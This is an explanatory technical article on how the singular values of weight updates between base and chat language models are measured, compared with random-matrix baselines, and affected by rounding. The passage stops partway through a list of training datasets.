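# Singular-value structure of the weight differences between base and chat language models

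## What is a weight difference, and what does its singular value decomposition show?

A large language model consists mostly of matrices of numbers, called its weights. To make a chat model, developers usually train a base model on a very large body of text, then train it further on conversations, ranked answers or graded problems. This further training doesn't change the architecture. He and Cao (2026) point out in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* that every weight matrix keeps its dimensions and only the numbers inside it change. Subtracting each base matrix from the matching chat matrix therefore gives a weight difference. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits each difference matrix into separate channels and orders them by strength. Researchers use it to study whether chat training makes a few strong changes or many weak ones, and how those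 changes relate to what the model had already learned.

### Base models, chat models and post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since the text could be from an exam paper. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into a chat model, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering.

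The usual recipe has three stages, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, follows in the standard order. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training, describes the three stages as teaching form, taste and judgment.

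The amount of data differs widely between stages. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million reasoning traces for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RL. The stages themselves also vary between models. The *Ministral 3* (2026) models go through SFT and then an online form of DPO, in which a reward model ranks fresh samples from the model being trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026) replaces DPO with RL against a learned reward model. The *Olmo 3* (2025) family includes "RL-Zero" versions that skip SFT and DPO and start RL from the base model. The difference between a base and a chat model can therefore cover one stage of training or several, so anyone comparing two models has to state which stages separate them.

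### The seven matrices of a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which reads and adds to a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Most of the weights in a layer are in seven matrices. Four belong to attention, which moves information between tokens, and three to the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) lists the shapes below for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model whose hidden state has 896 numbers.

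| Matrix | Shape (outputs × inputs) | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 896 × 896 | turns the current token's state into a description of what to look for |
| Key | 128 × 896 | turns each token's state into a label that queries can match |
| Value | 128 × 896 | turns each token's state into the content to pass on |
| Output | 896 × 896 | maps the collected content back into the hidden state |
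| Gate | 4864 × 896 | computes how far to open each of 4,864 intermediate units |
| Up | 4864 × 896 | computes the content of those units |
| Down | 896 × 4864 | maps the gated units back into the hidden state |

In this model, the query and output matrices are square and the other five are rectangular. The key and value matrices are narrow because the model uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several queries share one set of keys and values. In older designs without it, these two matrices are also square. A 4864 × 896 matrix can write into at most 896 independent directions of a 4,864-dimensional space, so fine-tuning can make it write in directions that the base matrix never used. The three feed-forward matrices hold about 88% of the entries in a layer, so a figure that pools all entries mostly describes them, while an average over matrices counts the small key matrix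 as much as the large gate matrix.

### The update and its size

The update to a weight matrix is ΔW = W₁ − W₀, where W₀ is the matrix before a stage of training and W₁ is the matrix after it. Updates from successive stages add up, so the SFT update plus the update from the RL stage that follows equals the total change from the base model.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's only makes sense if the chat model was trained from that base. Altaf compared the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights, as for two unrelated networks. The true parent was a checkpoint from a late phase of pretraining, published only as a side branch, and its similarity to the SFT model was 0.995. The mistake would not have been visible in the singular values, because the difference between the unrelated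 models had a spectrum much like that of a genuine update.

Most studies measure the size of an update by its Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the ordinary length of the vector formed by laying out the matrix entries in one long row. The sum of squares is called the energy of the matrix. The relative update size, ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W₀‖_F, is the norm of the update divided by the norm of the starting weights.

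This ratio ranges from 0.03% to 29% across the 12 training chains that *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examines, each consisting of a base model and one or more post-training stages. The lowest value is for a DPO stage on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the highest is for heavy SFT of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on reasoning data. Altaf's seven pairs of base and instruct (chat) models range from 1.2% to 12.7%. The ratio is much higher for models that developers retrain on very large amounts of code or mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B differs from its base by 156%, so the update has a larger norm than the original weights.

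### The singular value decomposition

Any matrix W can be written as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are mutually perpendicular, unit-length input directions, and the columns of U are output directions with the same properties. Σ is a diagonal matrix whose non-negative diagonal entries, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, are the singular values, which together form the spectrum. An m × n matrix has min(m, n) singular values, so the gate matrix above has 896.

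The decomposition is easier to grasp from what happens to an input x. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, write the product as a sum:

Wx = σ₁u₁(v₁ᵀx) + σ₂u₂(v₂ᵀx) + …

Each term is a channel that reads how much of the input lies along vᵢ, scales that amount by σᵢ, and writes the result along uᵢ. (He and Cao place the input to the left of the matrix, so in their formulas U reads and V writes.) An update ΔW also consists of such channels, and since W₁x = W₀x + ΔWx, they add their output to that of the base matrix W₀.

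Because the directions are perpendicular, the energy of a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. Keeping the k strongest channels and dropping the rest therefore gives the closest possible matrix with k channels, as measured by the Frobenius norm. That matrix may not be the one that best preserves the model's behaviour, which matters a good deal for language models.

Suppose W₀ is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so it doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. If training changes the rows to (1.92, −0.28) and (0.56, 0.96), the update ΔW has rows (−0.08, −0.28) and (0.56, −0.04). Its energy, the sum of its squared entries, is 0.0064 + 0.0784 + 0.3136 + 0.0016 = 0.40. The energy of W₀ is 5, so the relative update size is √(0.40/5), or about 28%.

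The two columns of this update, (−0.08, 0.56) and (−0.28, −0.04), happen to be perpendicular, which saves the algebra. The input directions are then simply the two coordinate axes, the singular values are the lengths of the columns, and the output directions are the columns divided by their lengths:

| Channel | Reads | Scales by | Writes | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.566 | (−0.14, 0.99) | 0.32 |
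| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.283 | (−0.99, −0.14) | 0.08 |

The stronger channel sends part of the first input coordinate to the second output, whereas the base matrix sent that coordinate only to the first. This channel holds 80% of the update's energy, a share that means little without the value for a random matrix. A 2 × 2 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has about 89% of its energy in its stronger channel on average, so this update is, if anything, less concentrated than a random one.

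### The spectrum of the update and the spectrum of the weights

In the example, W₁ has singular values 2 and 1, the same as W₀, because training rotated the matrix's outputs by about 16 degrees without stretching them. Comparing the full matrix's singular values before and after training therefore correctly shows no change in them, even though decomposing ΔW shows a 28% change with two active channels.

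Researchers decompose both the weight difference ΔW and the full weight matrices, often under similar titles. Altaf decomposes ΔW, while He and Cao decompose the full matrices of the base and post-trained models and compare the results. Yunis, Patel and colleagues, in *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks*, track the full weights during training and observe that the large singular values grow much faster than the rest. Qi and colleagues use both approaches, and also write ΔW in the basis of W₀'s singular vectors, which lets them separate rescaling of old channels from mixing between them.

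By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W₀ + ΔW can differ from the corresponding singular value of W₀ by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. The actual change may be far smaller than this limit. In the example, the limit is 0.566 and the change is zero. Large models behave similarly. In the Qwen3 model with the 29% update, Qi and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99993 between the singular values before and after training. This is a lenient test because the largest values dominate the cosine. On their stricter test, the largest change in any singular value averaged 8.6% of the matrix's largest singular value.

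A stable spectrum of W probably cannot show whether a change to the weights is useful or ruinous. Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded, roughly, that post-training does little, because it barely alters the effective rank of the full weights, a measure of how many channels a matrix uses. Altaf tested this inference by adding random updates to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, each matched in size to the real update. The random updates changed the effective rank by about 0.5%, compared with 0.13% for the real one. They also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%, whereas the real update yields an instruct model that scores 64.5% with its own prompt format. The test covers only one model and one task, but the difference in accuracy is very large.

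In a further variant of Altaf's experiment, a random update with exactly the same singular values as the real ΔW, but with random directions, left accuracy at 5.8%. The singular values describe how an update's strength is distributed, but its effect on the model also depends on the singular vectors.

### Why the rank of an update matters

People study these spectra for several reasons. Interpretability researchers want to know what chat training changes in a model. Some suspect that it mostly selects a style of answering, in which case one might expect the weight changes to be small and orderly. Engineers who serve many fine-tuned versions of one base model want to store the base once and compress each update, so they need to know which parts of the update they can drop. The most influential source of interest, however, is a training method.

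Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes W₀ and restricts the update to a product ΔW = BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update has at most r channels. A full update to a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million entries, while the two factors with r = 4 have 98,304 in total. They justified this restriction with the hypothesis that the change in weights during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank", so a few channels should be enough.

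Their measurements supported it for the tasks of the time. When they adapted the query and value matrices of GPT-3 to translate questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% with r = 1 and 73.5% with r = 64, close to the 73.8% of full fine-tuning. They also trained the same model separately with r = 8 and r = 64 and compared the learned directions. Only the strongest direction largely agreed between the two runs, and they took the others to be mostly noise.

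These results now matter more as history than as evidence about chat models, because Hu and colleagues adapted one model to one narrow task at a time and changed only attention matrices. Their method also forced the updates to be low rank, so the results can show that a low-rank update is enough for a task, but not that unrestricted training would produce one. They cautioned that a small r would not suit every task, such as adapting a model to a language absent from its pretraining. But when Biderman and colleagues (2024), whose work Altaf reviews, later measured unrestricted updates, they found that holding 90% of the energy of a full fine-tuning update takes 10 to 100 times as many channels as LoRA users typically allow.

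## How should the rank of an update be measured, and against what?

Strictly, the rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This number is of little use here because unrestricted training almost never leaves a singular value at exactly zero, so nearly every update has the highest rank its shape allows. Five less strict measures are common, including the one Biderman and colleagues used, which is the number of channels that hold 90% of an update's energy. The five can differ almost a hundredfold for a single matrix, and none of them means much without a comparison to its value for a matrix of random numbers.

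### The five measures

The table below is for a matrix with 1,000 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 999 equal to 1. Here pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² is channel i's share of the energy, and qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ is its share of the sum of the singular values.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest | 1,000 |
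| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 986 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest number of channels whose shares pᵢ add up to at least 90% | 891 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 110 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁, the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest channel | 11 |

The singular values in the example add up to 1,009, and the energy is 100 + 999 = 1,099. The threshold is 1% of 10, or 0.1, and every singular value exceeds it. The entropy is ln 1009 − (10/1009) ln 10 = 6.894, and the entropy effective rank is its exponential, 986. Reaching 90% of the energy takes 989.1 units. The strong channel supplies 100, so 890 weak channels must supply the rest. The participation ratio is 1,099² divided by the sum of the fourth powers, 10,999. The stable rank is 1,099/100.

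All these numbers correctly describe the matrix, which has a thousand working channels, one of them ten times as strong as any other. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial for psychologists, explains effective dimensionality as the number of equally strong, independent dimensions that would be equivalent to the real, unequal ones. If a matrix has exactly k working channels, all equally strong, four of the measures give k and the energy rank gives 0.9k. When the channels are unequal, the measures differ in how much each channel counts.

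Three of the five belong to one family. The Rényi entropies measure how evenly a set of shares is spread, and each has an order α that sets how heavily the large shares count. The exponential of the Rényi entropy of the energy shares is

R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, every nonzero share contributes 1 to the sum, so R₀ is the strict rank. The threshold count is the same count with a cutoff. At α = 2, R_α is the participation ratio. As α goes to infinity, the largest share dominates the sum and R_α approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank. Altaf points out that R_α never increases with α, whatever the matrix, so finding that the values decrease in the example, from 1,000 to 110 to 11, doesn't reveal anything specific to that matrix.

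The entropy effective rank is closely related to this family. Roy and Vetterli proposed it in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for signal processing, where the strict rank is hard to minimise because it only takes whole values. The effective rank uses the shares q, which are more even than the energy shares p, so strong channels count for less. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula that raises the singular values to the power 1 or 2 before taking shares, and uses 1. With the power 2, the measure would be the Rényi family member at α = 1, and the example's effective rank would be 723 instead of 986.

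The names of these measures are used inconsistently. Rudelson and Vershynin introduced the stable rank in *Sampling from large matrices* (2007), where they called it the numerical rank and described it as a stable relaxation of the rank. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) lists "effective rank" as another name for it. In work on language models, "effective rank" usually means Roy and Vetterli's entropy measure, and "numerical rank" usually means a threshold count. Two papers can therefore report values of "effective rank" for the same update that differ by a factor of 90.

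The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. If the cutoff in the example moves from 1% to just over 10% of the largest singular value, the count falls from 1,000 to 1. Real spectra slope more gently, but the cutoff still affects the result. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the update's count was 2% below that of a matrix of random numbers at a 1% cutoff and 18% below at a 10% cutoff.

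The best measure depends on its use. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, prefer the entropy effective rank to the stable rank because they want to know how far they can compress a weight matrix. In models they had trained to have concentrated spectra, cutting each matrix to its effective rank preserved quality, while cutting further sharply reduced it. The stable rank could not predict that point, since it can stay near one when a single channel dominates many others that the model still needs. Their evidence comes from full weight matrices trained with a special method and may not carry over to updates, but it does show that a low stable rank does not guarantee that the weaker channels can be safely removed.

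### The value for a random matrix

A large m × n matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one has no special direction, yet its singular values are far from equal. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, gives the distribution of its squared singular values as the matrix becomes large. Apart from its overall scale, the distribution depends only on the ratio of m to n.

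The stable rank needs only the upper edge of this distribution. Vershynin's *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives the relevant theorems. When m is at least n, the largest singular value comes close to √m + √n and the smallest to √m − √n. If the entries are Gaussian, √m + √n is also an upper limit on the expected largest value at any size, so the result doesn't depend on the matrix being enormous. The matrix has mn entries with an average square of one, so its energy is about mn. Dividing by the square of the largest singular value gives a stable rank of

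mn / (√m + √n)²

For a square matrix, m = n and this becomes n²/(2√n)² = n/4, a quarter of full rank. The energy per channel is n, so a typical singular value is √n. By chance alone, the strongest channel reaches 2√n and so holds four times the energy of a typical one.

The same law gives values for the other measures. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix they are roughly as follows.

| Measure | One 10 and 999 ones | Random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix |
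|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 1,000 | 987 |
| Entropy effective rank | 986 | 805 |
| 90% energy rank | 891 | 510 |
| Participation ratio | 110 | 500 |
| Stable rank | 11 | 250 |

The example is more evenly spread than random numbers by the first three measures, but about 23 times more concentrated by the stable rank. This is because its weaker channels are exactly equal, which never happens with random numbers, and its strongest channel is much larger than would occur by chance. Real updates have uneven tails as well as strong leading channels, and those in Altaf's experiments fell below the random value on all five measures, though by very different amounts. The update for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B was 2% below by the threshold count and 78% below by the stable rank. Altaf initially took this update to be close to noise because it had 97% of the maximum threshold count.

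A baseline also has to match the shape of the matrix. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula gives noise a stable rank of 0.25 of full rank in the square query and output matrices, 0.49 in the feed-forward matrices and 0.53 in the narrow key and value matrices. A stable rank of 0.25 therefore matches noise in a query matrix but is about half the noise value in a gate matrix. The participation ratio of noise also depends on shape. From the mean and variance of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, it is 1/(1 + λ) of full rank, where λ is the shorter dimension divided by the longer. This gives 0.50 for a square matrix and 0.88 for the key and value matrices.

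Altaf checked the stable-rank formula on the difference between two independent random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise. The stable rank matched the prediction to within 0.01 for every matrix shape. A fresh Gaussian matrix for each weight matrix gave nearly the same average, 0.434 against 0.436. The random matrix doesn't have to match the update's overall scale, since scale doesn't affect any of the five measures. Altaf averages each measure over all the matrices of a model and reports the gap to noise, which is one minus the ratio of the update's average to the noise average. A gap of 0 means the update looks random, and a gap near 1 means it is far more concentrated. The gap is most reliable for comparing different updates by the same measure. The threshold count of noise is already 99.6% of the maximum, so a small gap in that measure can't be compared directly with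 a large gap in stable rank.

The psychologist John Horn proposed a comparison of this kind in 1965, keeping only the factors in a data set whose eigenvalues exceed those that random data would produce. For weights, a Gaussian matrix is a very weak baseline, because pretrained weights are already well below noise in stable rank, and so is the difference between two unrelated networks. A large gap in stable rank between an update and a Gaussian matrix rules out pure noise, but it cannot show that chat training did anything special. Showing that requires a comparison with updates from training on other kinds of text.

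### Why the full weight matrix barely registers an update

Some studies compare a measure of the full matrix W before and after training instead of computing ΔW. This reveals little about the update. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, which is small when the update is small and spread across many directions.

The largest singular value of a random square update is twice the typical (root-mean-square) one. If the update's relative size is 12.7%, like that of the real post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B, no singular value of W can move by more than about 25% of W's typical singular value. The leading singular values of a pretrained matrix are several times the typical one, so they can change by only a few percent. The smallest could change by a large factor, which is why Altaf ran the comparison rather than relying on the inequality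 alone.

In practice, a random update stays well inside the limit. Treated as a long vector of entries, it is almost perpendicular to W, so their energies add. An update with 12.7% of W's norm raises the total energy by 0.127², or 1.6%. A measure such as the entropy effective rank, which depends on the relative sizes of hundreds or thousands of singular values, then changes very little. According to Altaf, Biderman and colleagues found that the spectrum of a fully fine-tuned matrix resembled that of the pretrained matrix plus faint Gaussian noise, and saw nothing unusual in it. However, a structured update and a noisy one would probably both look like that in the spectrum of the full matrix.

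### Does an unchanged effective rank show that post-training is superficial?

The question matters because of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. To look for evidence in the weights, Wu and colleagues compared base and instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. They computed the entropy effective rank of the weight matrices W in three randomly selected layers of each model. The values for base and instruct models were almost identical. For example, the key matrix in layer 4 of Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both. Across all layers, the effective rank averaged about 85% of the maximum.

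They inferred from this that post-training largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights, and so the knowledge from pretraining. They took this as support for the hypothesis.

Altaf confirmed the measurement on two of Wu and colleagues' model pairs, finding that post-training changed the average effective rank by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues could easily have missed changes this small because they rounded each value up to a whole number, and one unit is about 0.1% of an effective rank of 935. The inference they drew is much weaker, because effective rank depends only on the singular values, and training can rotate a matrix's directions without changing any of them, as in the 2 × 2 example from the previous section. We therefore can't tell from an unchanged effective rank whether training preserved the singular subspaces or scrambled them.

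Altaf's random-update test from the previous section supports the same objection with a working model, Qwen3-0.6B. Random updates of the same size as the real one changed the effective rank of W by only 0.5%, which would also count as negligible by Wu and colleagues' reasoning, yet they cut GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 points.

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from overlong answers. Between 29% and 59% of the damaged models' answers reached the 256-token limit, compared with 5% for the intact base model. But even among the answers that finished, only 7–8% were right, compared with 63% for the base model. The chat model's accuracy fell similarly, from 64.5% to 11.9%, when Altaf added noise of this size to it.

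A sceptic could object that the chat model had its own prompt format. With the base model's prompt, which contains eight worked examples, the base weights plus the real update scored only 19.9%. Altaf attributes much of this to long, chat-style reasoning, since 59% of the answers ran out of tokens. Of the finished answers, 42% were right, still well below the base model's 63%. This hybrid also isn't quite the released model, because it kept the base model's embeddings (the vectors that represent each token), which post-training had changed by 13%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, would have been misleading too. On Wikipedia articles, it rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with random updates and to 50.1 with the real one, because a chat model is no longer good at continuing plain articles.

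Part of Wu and colleagues' observation holds up. In all seven base and instruct pairs that Altaf measured, the real update changed the effective rank of W less than a random update of the same size did, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8. Post-training evidently disturbs the spectrum less than a random change would, which could be a sign of orderly change. This is a much weaker claim than that post-training is superficial, and it can only be seen by comparison with a random update. One clear counterexample, such as the damage test, is enough to show that a nearly unchanged effective rank doesn't imply that little happened. The counterexample leaves the superficiality hypothesis open, since other evidence for it comes from what models write. It also doesn't settle whether the effective rank of ΔW is useful as a cutoff for editing an update, which Wu and colleagues also propose.

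### Changes too small to store

All of this assumes that subtracting two released files gives the change that training made. Rounding can hide some of that change, because developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant binary digits. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers is between 0.39% and 0.78% of their size, so a weight has to change by roughly 0.2–0.4% before its stored value can move. For a weight of 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, and a change of less than half of that may not alter the stored value.

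Rounding can distort an update during training or afterwards. If the optimiser keeps the weights in bf16, it loses each step that is too small to change the rounded value, so small steps never accumulate. If it keeps a 32-bit master copy, small steps accumulate until they cross a rounding boundary, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. In an RL run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with such a master copy, over 99.4% of the bf16 weights still stayed the same from one step to the next. In a first round of experiments, Altaf made the more serious mistake of keeping the weights in bf16 throughout. As a result, 77–98% of them never changed, and the "update" that remained was an artefact of rounding. When Altaf repeated the runs with 32-bit weights, at most one weight in about 100,000 was unchanged.

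The simplest check on a pair of released models is to count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero. A fixed tolerance works poorly because it can hide large relative changes in small weights. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged, although it has moved by more than a hundred bf16 steps. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a tolerance proportional to the weight, small enough that only identical stored values count as unchanged. In the released models they examined, SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and RL left between 36% and 92%. When they raised the learning rate in RL, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, as one would expect if many of the "unchanged" weights had received updates smaller than a rounding step.

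Altaf estimates a rounding floor to show which channels of an update are real, which counting zeros doesn't do. The method simulates a random rounding error of up to half a bf16 step on every weight in both files, and the floor is the largest singular value of the resulting error matrix. By Weyl's inequality, rounding alone cannot create a channel stronger than this floor, so any that exceeds it must contain some real change. The simulation overstates the noise when a weight barely moves, because the two rounding errors are then the same and cancel exactly. It is best to report both the zero count and the rounding floor.

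For most of the released pairs that Altaf tested, over 90% of the channels were above the floor. The clear exceptions had small updates:

| Update | Relative size | Entries exactly zero | Channels above the rounding floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 39% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% | 52% | 3% |

Rounding two files independently produces an error of very roughly 0.2% of the norm of the weights, so the last two updates are barely larger than the rounding error. By the threshold count they still have more than 90% of full rank, because rounding adds many tiny singular values. The stable rank largely ignores those values, but here it describes a few real channels mixed with rounding error. Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training or RL from either update, which seems right.

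### Checking that one model descends from the other

The other check is whether the base model is the SFT model's actual parent. In the OLMo 2 1B case from the previous section, the obvious base was not, and the difference between the two unrelated networks had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the genuine SFT update and far below the 0.336 of noise. Trained matrices have strong leading channels of their own, so subtracting one from another leaves a concentrated spectrum even when they share no training history.

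The size of the difference is more informative. If two matrices have equal norms and a cosine similarity of c, their relative difference is √(2 − 2c). Unrelated networks, with c = 0, should differ by about 141%. The true parent, with c = 0.995, should differ from the SFT model by 10%, and Altaf measured 9.8%. A less obvious mistake would be to use one of two exploratory checkpoints from the same phase of pretraining as the base. Both have a similarity of 0.991 to the SFT model, so using either would inflate the update to about 13%.

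The size of the weight difference alone can't show that two models are unrelated, however, because heavy retraining can produce a difference just as large, as it did with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The cosine better distinguishes unrelated models from heavily retrained ones. It was between 0.20 and 0.60 for the heavily retrained code and mathematics models that Altaf examined, and at least 0.99 for all seven base and instruct pairs.

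## How quickly do the singular values of real updates decay, and does chat training leave a distinctive shape?

The singular values of a typical update fall steeply over the first few channels and then slowly over the rest. When Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the strongest channel in each matrix of the update held 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% in random matrices of the same shapes. Holding 90% of the energy took 54% of the channels, compared with 72% in the random matrices. Released chat models have the same kind of spectrum, as do models trained on encyclopedia articles, Python code and even text with its words in random order, so the shape is not specific to chat training.

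### A few strong channels and a long tail

Counting singular values at several cutoffs shows how quickly they decay. The figures below are averages over all attention and feed-forward matrices in Altaf's instruction-tuning updates to two small base models.

| Share of singular values that reach | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the largest | 97% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 5% of the largest | 89% | 76% | 98% |
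| 10% of the largest | 79% | 46% | 96% |

In the SmolLM2 update, more than half of the singular values are below a tenth of the largest. The singular values of a random square matrix decay much more slowly, with a median of about 40% of the largest.

An update like this is both nearly full rank and highly concentrated. In the Qwen model, for example, each gate matrix has 896 channels, and the updates to these matrices have an average stable rank of about 57. The strongest channel therefore holds roughly 1/57 of the energy, or 1.7%. That is about 16 times the average channel's share, but the other 895 channels together still hold 98%.

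A single outlying channel doesn't explain the concentration. Removing the strongest channel from each matrix raises the average stable rank of the Qwen update only from 0.097 to 0.126 of full rank, still well below the 0.440 for noise treated the same way.

Updates are usually described as "nearly full rank" on the basis of counting the singular values above a cutoff. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), whose work Altaf reviews, found that updates from RL and preference training reach 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank, using an unstated cutoff. Noise reaches 99.6% at a 1% cutoff, so an update can score in this range even if its strength is spread very unevenly across its singular values.

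Instruction-tuning updates are, on average, more concentrated than the pretrained weights they modify, which is a more demanding comparison than noise. As a fraction of full rank, the average stable rank is 0.097 for the update and 0.178 for the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 0.025 and 0.140 in SmolLM2-360M. The pattern does not hold for every type of matrix. The threshold count does not show the difference in the Qwen model, where it is 97–98% of the maximum for both the update and the weights.

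### Seven released chat models

Developers train their chat models for much longer than this, and on more varied data. Altaf measured seven released pairs of base and instruct models with up to 8 billion parameters. The last column of the table gives the average number of channels per matrix that are stronger than the strongest channel of a random matrix with the same shape and energy. All other values are fractions of full rank.

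| Pair | Threshold count | Noise | Stable rank | Noise | Channels above the noise maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.086 | 0.354 | 30 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.964 | 0.996 | 0.039 | 0.356 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.280 | 0.434 | 22 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.342 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.969 | 0.996 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 100 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.959 | 0.993 | 0.075 | 0.336 | 140 |
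| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.082 | 0.373 | 243 |

Every update's threshold count is within four percentage points of the value for noise, but its stable rank is 1.6 to 9 times lower than that of noise. Dozens or hundreds of channels are stronger than any that noise would produce, although they are few relative to the size of the matrix.

The degree of concentration varies widely and doesn't follow model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B is an outlier, with a stable rank almost three times that of Altaf's own instruction-tuning update to the same base, and Altaf has no explanation for the difference. The threshold count for Qwen2.5-1.5B is somewhat uncertain because of rounding.

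The updates in chat models are not consistently more or less concentrated than those in models that developers retrained for other purposes, which suggests that chat training does not produce a characteristic degree of concentration. The update in the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B has a stable rank of 0.194 and is more concentrated than that of the instruct model from the same base. At 1.5 billion parameters, the instruct model's update is the more concentrated, with a stable rank of 0.051, compared with 0.191 for the code model and 0.200 for the mathematics model. These comparisons do not control for the size of the update, since the specialist models differ from their bases by 89–156% and the two instruct models by only 1.2% and 7.8%.

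### Earlier measurements

Ryu, Seo and Yoo compared the spectra of updates with noise in their 2023 paper *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*. They fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, on text classification and similar tasks. They plotted the update's singular values at successive points in training, beside the Marchenko–Pastur curve for a random matrix. The spectrum soon became steep, and its effective rank was much lower than that of the base weights. The effective rank of any one matrix's update also varied between tasks in ways they could not predict. They wanted to compress the updates, so the strong leading channels were the useful part.

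Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, emphasised the tail instead. They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and decomposed the updates at eight checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the number of channels needed for 90% of the energy was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with more training. They suggested this might explain why LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on code. After 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the problems in a programming test, while LoRA with 256 channels solved 22.4%.

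In one query matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined, about 2,000 of the 4,096 channels held 90% of the energy of the weights, and the update had a spectrum of similar shape. A random square matrix of that size needs about 51% of its channels, or roughly 2,090, to hold the same share. The 90% energy rank therefore hardly distinguishes this matrix or its update from noise, which may be why they saw nothing extraordinary in the spectra.

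Biderman and colleagues analysed only this continued pretraining on code and warned that instruction tuning might give updates of lower rank. Altaf's results suggest that it doesn't, at least in small models. The instruction-tuning updates need 54% of their channels for 90% of the energy in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 44% in SmolLM2-360M. In a matrix with 896 channels, 54% is about 485, or 30 times a LoRA rank of 16. The model may still need fewer channels than this to follow instructions. As Biderman and colleagues point out, unrestricted training may find a high-rank solution even when a low-rank one exists, and rebuilding a matrix accurately may take more channels than performing the task.

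### Training on instructions, articles and code

Released models differ in so many ways that they cannot show what the training data contributes. Altaf therefore trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, except the embeddings, on four kinds of text:

- 10,000 instructions with answers, from a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset
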